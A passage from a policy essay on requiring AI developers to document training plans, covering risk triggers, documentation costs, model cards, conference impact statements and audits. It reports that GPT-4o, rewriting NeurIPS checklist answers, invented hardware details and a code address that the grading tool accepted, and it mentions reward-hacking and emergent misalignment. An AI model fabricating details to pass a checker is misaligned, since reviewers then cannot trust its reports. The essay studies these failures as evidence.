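so the sample would probably miss them all. A rule meant to catch these models has to reach each one, either by covering everybody or by using features that dangerous models have in common.

We could learn nearly as much from a sample of models as from all of them, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of predictions in it and hardly at all on how many others exist. A thousand predictions would reveal overconfidence about equally well whether they came from 50,000 models or two million. Only the people chosen for the sample would have to take part.

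Lessons from small models may also fail to apply to large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses techniques that do little for small models, or even harm them, but help more as computation grows. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A student who tested it on a small model could correctly report that it made little difference there, but a company that relied on the report would badly underestimate the technique's effect on its own larger model.

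Emergent misalignment appears in both large and small models, but Betley and colleagues reported it in GPT-4o before Turner and colleagues reproduced it in much smaller models. The small models made the effect cheaper to study once researchers knew about it. That is valuable, but it doesn't show that collecting accounts of how student projects trained their models would have revealed the effect any sooner.

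The hope of learning from small models therefore supports documenting a random sample of them, or a custom among researchers of writing down what they expect. It is a weak basis for a legal duty on everyone, particularly in the United States, where the constitutional objection is strongest for unreleased research. Danger is a better basis, but only for models that could cause harm in some identifiable way.

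### A declaration for most models and an account for some

An intermediate design would ask most people for one line before training, and for a full account only if the project has a feature that makes harm more plausible. The line would say what the model is for, what data it learns from and that none of these four triggers applies:

- **Domain:** the model could help someone design or assess pathogens, toxins or cyberattacks, or it will inform decisions about people's health, liberty or livelihood.
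- **Autonomy:** the model will act outside a test environment without a person approving each action.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a reward will shape a model that produces text, code or actions.
- **Public release:** other people will be able to use or download a model that generates text, code, images or biological designs.

None of the triggers is based on computation. A person can usually answer all four questions in a minute or two, and a false answer is easier to expose than a thoughtless account, because anyone can check whether the model is on Hugging Face. One declaration could cover a batch of similar runs. A registry that received the declarations could also randomly select one in every few hundred and ask for a full account before training begins. Without the declarations, nobody would have a list of planned runs to sample from.

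The release trigger is the hardest to set. It applies only to models that generate something, because otherwise it would cover thousands of harmless classifiers. It would still cover an enormous number of fine-tuned chatbots. Their developers could reasonably refer to the original model's account, if there is one, and describe only what their own training should change and what it should leave unchanged.

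Under this design, a researcher who fine-tuned a chatbot on bad car maintenance advice and kept the model private would set off no trigger and would write one line. The model might become malicious, but it would have no users. If the researcher planned to release it, they would have to write an account and predict what the training should leave unchanged. The design would miss the tiny model that forgot its rule about pronouns, but this would not make the public less safe.

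### Three sample projects

By the same rule of thumb as for the medical summariser, the projects below all use far less computation than any legal threshold.

| | Digit classifier | Influenza model | Programming model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains it | A student on a course | A university laboratory | A graduate student |
| Operations | 4 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Domain | No | Yes | No |
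| Autonomy | No | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes |
| Public release | No | Planned | No |
| Document | One line | Full account | Full account |

The digit classifier has 100,000 weights and trains on each of 60,000 images ten times. The student writes: "Recognises handwritten digits from a standard public dataset, for coursework only; no trigger applies." A longer document might teach the student something about training, but the teacher should decide whether to require one.

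The laboratory fine-tunes a protein model with 650 million weights to predict which strains of influenza resist a drug, so that hospitals can choose treatments sooner. This project uses a fifth of the computation of the programming project but carries by far the most risk. In the account, the researchers say they expect accurate predictions for strains similar to those in their data. They give a 30% chance that the model will also be accurate for mutations that nobody has observed in nature. Such predictions could help someone looking for a resistant virus. The researchers choose a test for this ability, using existing laboratory results that they keep out of the training data, and decide not to release the weights if the model exceeds a certain accuracy.

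Deciding this before training matters because the laboratory would be eager to publish a surprisingly accurate model. The account should stay confidential. Epoch AI similarly withholds the details of safeguards from the public version of its database and gives them to people with a legitimate reason to ask.

The programming model comes from the student who rewarded passed tests but forgot to reward admitting failure. It has a billion weights and runs its code only in a sealed test environment, so it is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the design still asks for a full account. Writing the account would improve the experiment, and its forecast would add to what researchers know about cheating in reinforcement learning. Those are good reasons for a supervisor or a conference to ask for it. A law could sensibly require an account of reinforcement learning only when the model will also act autonomously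 or reach the public.

However, the student may decide to put the model online six months later, when it is too late to write down an honest expectation of how training would go. A rule could allow an account written afterwards, as long as it carries its real date and nobody treats its predictions as if they were made before training. Anyone who thinks they might release a model would do better to write the account at the start.

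## What it costs to write the documents

Researchers who agree that training accounts are useful might still resent writing them, because the hours come out of research. An afternoon per person can add up to many years of work across a field. A company can give the work to compliance staff, reuse one template for dozens of models and ask its lawyers what a vague question means. But a doctoral student has to do it alone, perhaps in the week before a conference deadline, when losing a day can mean waiting months for the next conference. Examiners and employers will judge the student on the research results, so the student gains little from writing a good account. If the form is long enough, some students will drop small experiments to avoid it.

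### Time spent on existing documents

There seem to be no published measurements of how long a training account takes to write. The closest figures are for datasheets. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 people at one large technology company, most of them engineers and data scientists. Each was asked to answer Gebru and colleagues' 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used. Most said this took between 30 minutes and three hours. One spent five or six hours, but said the questions took only an hour or two of that and the rest went on recording where the company already kept the information.

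Good datasheets would probably take longer. Only one of the 11 that the researchers analysed was consistently detailed, and the person who wrote it was the slowest participant. Other participants left questions blank or answered in a few words, and hardly anyone asked a colleague for help. They may have taken less trouble over a study exercise than they would at work, but they didn't expect much reward at work either. "My job is to ship stuff," one said. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

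A training account has fewer questions than a datasheet, and its author already knows most of the facts. However, many of its questions are the kind these participants found hardest. One participant objected to the form's question about what might make future uses of the data harmful, saying they "cannot predict the future".

Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, heard similar complaints from 24 practitioners in 11 countries, all of whom already worked on documentation in some way. The study didn't measure how long documentation took, but participants commonly called it tedious, largely because the information was scattered. One data scientist had to ask several people about a single feature of a dataset. Others were documenting models whose developers had left the company. These problems are worst when people write documents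 long after the work they describe.

A short account of a simple project may not take long to write. In Hofman and colleagues' preregistration study, each student filled in a form and built a model within 90 minutes.

Documentation can also save time. Gebru and colleagues concede that writing a datasheet "will always take time", but expect its authors to spend less time answering one-off questions. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) cites research in which poor documentation set off a chain of data problems in 20% of 53 cases, some of which forced people to abandon data or repeat work. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, examined 20 model cards and datasheets and found much that software engineers could reuse when specifying what a larger system must do. None of these studies compares hours saved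 with hours spent. Much of the time saved is other people's, so a student whose model nobody reuses may save none.

### Official estimates for the EU AI Act

Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission commissioned the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) to estimate the law's likely costs. The research institute CEPS and two consultancies divided each planned requirement into tasks, estimated how many minutes each task would take an average firm, and priced the time at €32 an hour. They checked their assumptions with companies through a workshop and a questionnaire. Nobody timed the work, so the figures are informed guesses about a draft law.

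| Requirement, for one AI product | Working time | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on programming and training | 3.6 hours | €115 |
| All documents and record-keeping | 37 hours | €4,390 |
| All five groups of requirements | 343 hours | €29,277 |

The entry for programming and training comes closest to an account of how a model was trained, and it makes up less than a tenth of the record-keeping time. Firms would spend far more time maintaining documents on the finished system and protecting confidential information. €3,200 of the €4,390 covers a twentieth of the cost of employing a data officer. On this estimate, writing about training costs little, and most of the expense comes from the compliance system around it.

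People who quote the study often leave out its limits. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used it to argue that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main costs would apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess students. The study assumed that about 10% of AI systems were high-risk. Firms that already did some of the work would also pay less. The largest item was a quality management system, a set of procedures by which a company checks its own work. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, but only providers of high-risk systems would need one, and some already had one.

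Industry estimates are higher. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put the annual cost at €300,000. The association represents companies that would pay these costs. More than €200,000 of its figure is for certification, which an account of how a model was trained wouldn't need unless lawmakers required it.

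The memo *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that compliance would take five people working full-time for three months per general-purpose model, or 2,250 hours at 1,800 working hours per person a year. The figure covers testing and quality management as well as documentation, and the memo's assumptions were deliberately conservative. A company training a frontier model could easily spare that much staff time, but a student could not, so a duty that applied to everyone who trains a model would have to be far lighter than the one in the memo.

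### The burden on small groups

Suppose an account takes ten hours to write, whoever writes it. That is 10% of a 100-hour student project, but only 0.05% of a 20,000-hour company project. The difference would be smaller in practice because a large project is harder to describe, but a form with fixed questions will still take up a larger share of a small group's time.

The evidence that documentation burdens small companies more than large ones is mostly anecdotal. One startup founder told Chang and Custis that documentation was a "luxury". The chief technology officer of another startup said the board would rather pay for another data scientist than for a risk manager. Large companies had to choose which of their many models to document. The researchers interviewed few people from each type of company and didn't compare their workloads. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis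 of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that the official European study calculated only total costs, which cannot reveal a disproportionate effect on smaller firms.

European policymakers have nevertheless accepted the complaint. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, including simpler technical documentation for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger firms. It expected this to save at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025). The German AI Association (2026) welcomed the package as a correction to "disproportionate burdens" on startups and smaller firms. A version of the package became law in July 2026. None of these figures covers universities, where students usually have no budget for compliance.

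The same approach would work for training accounts. A student could write one page and a company fifty, as long as both stated what they expected and what would show they were wrong. A university could also keep a library of tests, so that each student didn't have to invent a way to check for leaked data.

### The cost for a whole conference

Two hours for each of 20,000 conference submissions is 40,000 hours, or about 22 working years at 1,800 hours a year. NeurIPS had roughly 21,600 submissions to its main track in 2025, which raises the total to 24 years. More generally,

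working years = submissions × share covered × hours per account / 1,800

The table applies this to 21,600 submissions.

| Hours per account | Every paper | Half of papers | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 years | 3 years | 0.6 years |
| 2 | 24 years | 12 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 120 years | 60 years | 12 years |

Shortening the form can save as much time as exempting people from it. Writing a half-hour account of every paper would take the same total time as writing a two-hour account of each paper in a quarter of them.

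Writing accounts of 21,600 papers at two hours each would take 24 working years. If the average paper takes 500 hours, which is probably too low, the research itself takes 6,000 working years, so the accounts would add 0.4%. I think most researchers could bear that if the accounts were useful. At ten hours each, they would add 2% and would need to prevent many failed experiments to justify the time.

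The design with one-line declarations would take less time. If everyone spent two minutes on a declaration and a fifth of the papers also needed an account that took two hours to write, the total would be about five working years, or twelve if half the papers needed one. Half may be the more accurate estimate for a conference like NeurIPS, because many researchers use reinforcement learning or release their models.

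These totals are too high in some ways, because some papers involve no training and authors who resubmit a rejected paper can reuse its account. But they also leave out testing and projects that never become papers. The student with the medical summariser might write the account in two hours, but the clinician would then need about 30 hours to check the summaries. If every submission needed that much extra testing, the work would take 360 working years. A rule that requires only the written account, and lets people admit that nobody will run a test, therefore takes much less work to follow than one that also requires the tests.

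The two-hour figure is an assumption. NeurIPS already makes authors complete a checklist of 15 questions on topics such as reproducibility, limitations and safeguards. A survey could easily measure how long this takes, but the one that accompanied the conference's 2024 experiment with an AI assistant didn't include the question.

### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that gave authors feedback on their checklists before they submitted their papers. For each question, the tool gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the author's answer and justification, along with the text of the paper. GPT-4 then wrote suggestions and marked the answer as satisfactory or in need of improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

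Participation was voluntary. The researchers received 539 responses to the registration survey, and authors then submitted 234 checklists for 184 different papers. Only 63 people completed the follow-up survey. About 70% of them found the tool useful, and the same share planned to change their paper or checklist, though they were less enthusiastic than before they tried it.

On every checklist, the tool marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers as needing improvement, and on more than half of the checklists it marked at least 12. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness. In one case the tool treated a thought experiment as a real one, and its feedback was to add details of how the author had run it.

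Some authors made improvements. In 35 survey responses, they described changes they planned to make. The most common, in 14 responses, was a fuller justification of a checklist answer. Six promised more detail about experiments, data or computing, and two planned to correct a wrong answer. Authors submitted 40 of the papers more than once and changed at least one answer on 22 of them. Over half of the justifications they rewrote more than doubled in length. The longer justifications may be more informative, or the authors may have been trying to satisfy the tool. The experiment had no control group, so it can't show how many of the changes authors would have made anyway.

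To test whether authors could cheat, the researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the tool's feedback, without changing the papers. After three attempts, average scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o had invented a description of computer hardware for one paper and a web address for another's code, and the tool accepted both.

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would also be better at inventing plausible details. More importantly for estimating effort, the assistant gave authors extra work because it was designed to make them answer more carefully. Someone who wants to avoid that work would have AI write the answers instead.

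### Accounts written by AI

AI can write the factual part of a training account. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reported that software could already extract documentation from source code, but that model repositories on Hugging Face contain configuration files and no source code. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) applied language models to details such as how people collected and labelled a dataset. Someone about to train a model has the code, settings and data, so an AI system could describe the planned training in seconds. It could also add reasons, risks and probabilities convincing enough to pass a quick check.

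Having AI write the documents would greatly weaken the burden objection, but it would also remove much of the reason for the duty. The student with the programming model could ask AI for an account, file it unread, and never notice the missing reward for admitting failure or form a habit of thinking ahead. In interviews by Heger and colleagues, participants wanted as much automation as possible, but the researchers warned that it could defeat the purpose of making people reflect. They recommended automating simple tasks, such as recording technical details and attaching legal approvals, and leaving the judgements to people.

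An account written by AI would still have some value, because it would have a date and predictions that someone could score. But leading models did no better than chance when Chen and colleagues simply asked them to predict the results of training. Scoring a thousand such predictions would show how well AI predicts those results, and would provide very little evidence about whether the developers understood what they were doing.

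AI could also point out a fault that the student had missed, but the student would benefit only by reading the comment and acting on it. The simplest way to encourage this is to have AI ask questions while the student writes the answers. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) similarly prompted data scientists to consider the parts of a model card while they were still developing the model, without generating the text. Asking questions would save less time than automatic writing, but the student would spend that time on the plan instead of the form.

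Under a sensible rule, developers could use AI to fill in the facts but would write the reasons, the likely failures and the probabilities themselves, which might take half an hour for a small project. Nobody could reliably tell from the text whether the developer or an AI had written those parts. Careless developers would therefore let AI write everything in a minute, and the extra work would fall mainly on conscientious developers, who least need a rule to make them think. If the developer is a student, a supervisor could reduce this unfairness by asking them to explain the plan aloud for five minutes before training starts.

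## Whether anyone reads the documents

Developers may file their training accounts in a registry without anyone questioning them to find out whether they have thought their plans through. Critics expect developers to write these accounts carelessly and hardly anyone to read them. Each problem makes the other worse, because developers take less care when they expect no readers, and people stop reading when they expect stock wording with no specifics. Nobody has to write training accounts yet, so the evidence comes from model cards, researchers' statements about their work's effects on society, and company reports.

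### What developers leave out of model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 43% had a model card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that mark each section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
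| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Three quarters of the cards have a section on training, but these sections mostly contain facts that a developer already has on hand. About 40% of them list settings such as the number of passes through the data, 33% describe the data, and 25% give the steps needed to repeat the training. The developer's reasons for expecting the training to work are not among the main themes the researchers found.

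The limitations section requires more judgement, and Hugging Face's own research on its users found that this section and the one on uses were the hardest to write. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not intended for production. Such a disclaimer protects the developer, but readers don't learn from it what might go wrong.

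Two automatic tools for building models had inserted about 85% of the environmental sections, in template wording. Liang and colleagues welcome this because it makes developers more aware of their emissions. This automation works for quantities that software can measure, but it can't supply a developer's expectations.

A keyword search counts one sentence the same as a full page. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* assessed a smaller set of cards against the questions in Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal, and found that the information was often vague. In its sample from Hugging Face, the most popular models were no better documented than the others. This conflicts with the table above, perhaps because popular models' cards have more sections but not clearer ones.

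Puhlfürß and colleagues checked ten model cards against 43 requirements, drawn mainly from 26 ethical guidelines. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how the developer would keep checking the model's accuracy later. Four of the five cards praised by earlier researchers assessed the risks of using the model, compared with two of five cards for models trending on Hugging Face. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common any of this is.

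*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports better figures from a newer sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and the measures used to evaluate it, and about 60% named uses the model was not meant for. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, or how far people can understand why the model gives a particular answer. These figures don't show that practice has improved since 2022, because the researchers chose their cards and defined their categories differently.

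### Compulsory statements about impact

Developers could leave those sections empty because nobody required them to write anything. In 2020, by contrast, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

Most authors made some effort. NeurIPS let them declare the requirement not applicable, but only 10% did this or something close to it. The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers. The average statement was 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", while the one in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper was 4,337 words, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

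Authors were more willing to discuss benefits than harms. On average, each statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using such words. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of the authors finished their statement within an hour, and the great majority finished within two.

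Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed the wording of 300 of the statements. Some authors omitted negative consequences, some said there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. In a later blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Hullman described many of the statements as "fairly vacuous" because they brought up privacy or fairness without engaging with research on either. She thinks authors have little incentive to be frank, may write the statements at the last minute and often lack the training to judge social consequences.

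A lack of relevant expertise matters less when developers describe how they trained a model, though they still have an incentive to hide bad news. A student who builds a medical summariser may know little about health policy but should have some idea of why its training might work.

ICML, another leading AI conference, made it especially easy to write nothing of substance. Its 2025 call for papers required an impact statement but supplied a stock one that authors could copy word for word. The stock statement mentions many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". There seems to be no published count of how many papers use it. The wording may be honest for a paper that proves a theorem about averages, but readers can't tell from it whether an author thought hard and found nothing to highlight or didn't think about the consequences at all.

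The one-line declaration proposed for low-risk models would have a similar problem, because many people would copy it from a colleague. Its claims are factual, though, so they are easier to check.

Two music technology conferences allow a rough comparison of optional and compulsory ethics statements. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, found that 28% of papers at one conference in 2024 used an optional extra page for ethics, and 22% used it to discuss the possible ethical implications of their work. At the other, which required a statement, 49 of the 50 papers on AI had one. Many were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines, and few covered much beyond funding and the recruitment of participants.

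Requiring statements probably did produce more of them, but the guidelines for the required ones mainly covered funding, conflicts of interest and consent, so authors wrote about those. A rule that requires a probability and a test would at least make it obvious when either is missing.

### Whether better model cards attract users

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding detailed model cards affected downloads. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose documentation they did not change.

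| Models given new cards | Change in their downloads | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 16 | +29.0% (95% interval: 10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |
| Batch of 26 | +2.2% (95% interval: −1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |

The results suggest a large effect in the smaller batch and none in the larger one. The researchers think Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This explanation is unconvincing because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models were exposed to it too. Downloads rose by about 12% on average across all 42 models, but nearly all of that increase came from the 16 in the smaller batch.

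Downloads are also a poor measure of reading. A long card might make a model easier to find in a search, or make it look more professional to someone who never reaches the limitations. A frank document should sometimes reduce downloads by helping people avoid unsuitable models. For example, a hospital might choose another model after reading that the student gave the summariser a 60% chance of inventing more facts.

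There is little direct evidence of how people use model cards. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, a review of earlier research, Appel (2025) calls documentation the main resource practitioners use to understand and evaluate software. So people probably consult a card when they want to know how to run a model, but this doesn't show whether they also read its warnings. Researchers could easily test that by asking recent users what the card warned them about.

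### Investors and company reports

Financial markets are a better measure of how carefully people read compulsory documents, because investors who miss something lose money. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared the wording of American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with that of the same companies' earlier reports.

Companies tend to reuse most of the text from one report to the next, and when they change it, the news is usually bad. Shares of companies that changed their wording later did worse than shares of companies that kept it, by up to 1.88 percentage points a month after adjustment for standard measures of risk. Yet investors were slow to notice this valuable information, which the law had forced companies to publish, and prices hardly reacted when the reports came out.

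A training account would have fewer readers than a company report, and most of them would have less at stake. So the study is good evidence that publishing a document doesn't ensure that people pay attention to it. It also suggests that documents full of boilerplate can still be useful. These companies copied most of their text, yet a simple comparison with the previous version revealed which of them were heading for trouble. A registry of training accounts could run the same comparison on a developer's successive accounts and show readers only what had changed.

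### Reviewers, who have to look

Conference reviewers can't ignore a paper as easily as investors can ignore a report. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), includes a question about how the authors treated societal impact. A satisfied reviewer can answer just "yes", so the form doesn't show how carefully the reviewer checked.

Some reviewers use AI to do their reviewing. ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 because 398 reviewers broke its rules on AI use, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). These reviewers had to review in return for submitting their own work. Some of them may have read the papers and used AI only to write up their opinions. Still, giving reviewers another document to read would give them one more reason to rely on AI.

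When reviewers do notice a problem, authors often leave the research as it was. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns at ICLR, a third leading AI conference. It found 446 that appeared elsewhere after ICLR rejected them or their authors withdrew them. In 217 of these, the authors made no visible change in response to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, had new methods or procedures, such as a safety evaluation or restricted access to data.

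The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Authors often partly conceded the point while that reviewer could still change the paper's score, then dropped the concession after the paper was rejected, so they evidently paid attention to a reader who had power over them.

The 17% figure leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of the flag, and some flags may have been mistaken, in which case changing nothing was reasonable. The reviewers also came in only after the authors had collected data and run experiments. Authors might accept more suggestions from someone who reads a training account before training, when a change takes an afternoon instead of a month.

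### Value without many readers

Supporters of mandatory accounts reply that the writing is useful even if nobody reads it. Some researchers report this benefit in their own work. In the survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, some authors who supported impact statements considered the thinking the most valuable part, and 16% of respondents had asked for outside help. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) reports that several industry researchers recognised that looking for negative impacts early could improve how they framed a problem and designed a study.

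These are opinions, partly from people who already liked the idea. Neither study compared the work of researchers who wrote a statement with that of similar researchers who didn't. The students in Hofman and colleagues' study did change their behaviour when they filled in a preregistration form, but two researchers were in the room with them. Writing by itself could plausibly help, and it may help a careful author a lot, but there is little evidence that it helps people who write only because they have to.

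Another reply is that a few experts can read on behalf of everyone else. This already happens with prominent models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, went through OpenAI's system cards, and journalists and competitors also have reasons to read them. But this attention depends on the developer being famous. No watchdog will read 200 accounts of digit classifiers, and *Lazy Prices* shows that even professional investors can be slow to react to changes in company filings. For a small model, the most likely expert reader is a supervisor or colleague who reads the account because they know its author.

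An account can also be useful even if nobody reads it until something goes wrong, provided there is a copy with a trustworthy date. In Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod crash, the safety case let investigators see which dangers its authors had missed and why. If the medical summariser harmed a patient by leaving out a drug allergy, the student's account would show that nobody had planned to test for omissions.

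Applying the duty to every model for this reason would take a lot of developers' time, however. If one model in 10,000 eventually caused an incident serious enough to investigate, and each account took two hours to write, developers would spend 20,000 hours, or about 11 working years, for every account that an investigator opened. If the duty covered only a group of models in which one in 100 led to such an incident, the figure would fall to 200 hours.

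### AI systems as readers

The newest reply is that AI can read every account, however dull. A program could check that each account has all four parts, flag predictions that no result could contradict, find passages copied from other accounts, and compare the forecast with the published results.

An AI reader's reliability depends on the question. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) had an AI model classify 191 position papers, which argue for an opinion about the field, and then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat the exercise. Agreement between the two classifications was perfect (1.0) on whether the authors had explicitly said what would prove them wrong, but only 0.50 on the most subjective question. The perfect score is weak evidence of reliability, because hardly any of the papers contained such a statement, and two models that always answered "no" would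 also have scored 1.0. The scarcity of these statements suggests that researchers seldom write down what would change their minds unless somebody asks.

False alarms limit what AI can do alone. Suppose 5% of 20,000 accounts have a serious gap. A program that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others would produce

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 19,000 = 2,800 flags

of which about two thirds would be mistaken. At ten minutes per flag, people could check them all in 467 hours, compared with 3,333 hours to spend ten minutes on every account. That is a real saving, but somebody still has to do the 467 hours. If developers got the flags automatically and nobody followed up, they could rewrite the text until the program was satisfied. The NeurIPS checklist assistant accepted an invented web address under just those conditions.

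AI is also better able to notice gaps in an account than to judge the reasons it gives. It could point out that the student with the programming model has no test for cheating. It would find it much harder to judge whether the student is right that varied tests will prevent cheating, since leading models did badly on their own in Chen and colleagues' forecasting test. If AI also wrote the account, an AI reader may be reading a complete and well-organised document that no person has thought about.

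### Testing whether audits help

The objection that authors will write carelessly is strongest when everyone must file documentation and stock wording is enough. It is weaker when authors must name a test and a probability, and when someone with influence over them will ask about both before training. The objection that nobody will read the documents holds for most small models, but not for the few that watchdogs and regulators follow closely. AI can narrow this gap by selecting which documents a person should read.

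Random audits might narrow it further, because an author who can't tell whether an expert will read the account has to write as if one will. A conference could test this over two years. In the first year, every author who trained a model would submit an account, and nobody would audit the accounts. Before the second year, the organisers would pick half the research groups at random and warn them that an expert would compare one in five of their accounts with the finished paper and publish a verdict. Graders who didn't know the year or the group would then score a random sample of accounts from each half in each year. They might record, for instance, whether an account made at least one prediction that was specific to the model and that a result could contradict.

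If audits raise the share of such accounts from p₁ to p₂, the number of accounts to grade in each half is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. For a rise from 30% to 40%, n is about 350. Grading that many from each half in both years, at half an hour each, would take about 700 hours. The true number would be somewhat higher, because accounts from the same research group resemble one another. Graders could practise on documents that already exist, such as the EMNLP 2025 papers and checklists that *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) assembled from that language-processing conference.

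Better-written accounts might still make no difference to the models. A commenter on Hullman's post proposed excusing a random half of NeurIPS papers from the impact statement and checking a year later whether their effects were worse. Effects on society would be very hard to measure in a year, but the same design suits training accounts because the outcomes come sooner. Researchers could count how often teams in each half had to repeat a training run because of a fault in the plan, and how often they found unwanted behaviour before release.

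Organisers could also check directly whether reviewers read the accounts. With the reviewers' general consent, they could remove something important from a few accounts, such as the test for a failure that the author considers likely, and count how many reviewers report the gap. They could give the same accounts to an AI reader to see whether it catches the gaps that reviewers miss.

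## Enforcement by conferences, journals, repositories and funders

A conference can audit its authors because researchers need somewhere to publish. Funders, universities, journals and the websites that host models and papers have similar power over academics, and can use it on projects far too small to be affected by SB 53 or most of the EU AI Act. Each one's influence depends heavily on when it can first ask for an account of how a model was trained.

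| Body | What it can withhold | When it can first ask |
|---|---|---|
| Funder or university | Money or computing time | Before training |
| Conference or journal | Publication | After training, unless it requires earlier registration |
| Model repository | Hosting for the model | When someone uploads the model |
| Paper repository | Hosting for the paper | When someone uploads the paper |

### From impact statements to a checklist

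Conferences have the most experience of making AI researchers write about harm. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a proposal first published in 2018, asked reviewers to insist that authors consider all reasonable effects of their work on society, good and bad. It pointed out that reviewers in many fields could start with the next paper they were given, without a new rule.

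Hecht and colleagues argued that conferences should still publish a paper that seems likely to do more harm than good, but that reviewers should be very critical of a similar grant application, because researchers aren't entitled to public money for work that hurts the public. They also expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology, and replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they describe the benefits of their work. The same reply applies to training accounts, since anyone who starts an expensive training run already expects something from it.

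According to Matthews in *Embracing Critical Voices*, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, later disbanded its group that had made the proposal. But NeurIPS took up the idea and made impact statements compulsory in 2020. It also reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality, though not for a poor statement alone. Reviewers could flag papers, and ethics advisers then looked at the 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

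The statement stayed in that form for a year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these matters. The new checklist included questions such as whether authors had described the limitations of their work. Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight to nine pages.

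Beygelzimer and colleagues put the checklist in the paper template, hoping to make authors think about responsible research early on. But most authors have finished training their models by the time they open the template.

### What NeurIPS checks

NeurIPS now desk-rejects papers that omit the checklist, which means it refuses them on formal grounds, usually before any reviewer reads them. Its 2026 instructions require authors to answer each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. A "no" is generally not a reason to reject the paper, which is sensible because punishing honest answers would encourage false ones. But "N/A" can mean either that a question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available, so only the justification distinguishes a paper with no experiments from one whose authors kept no records.

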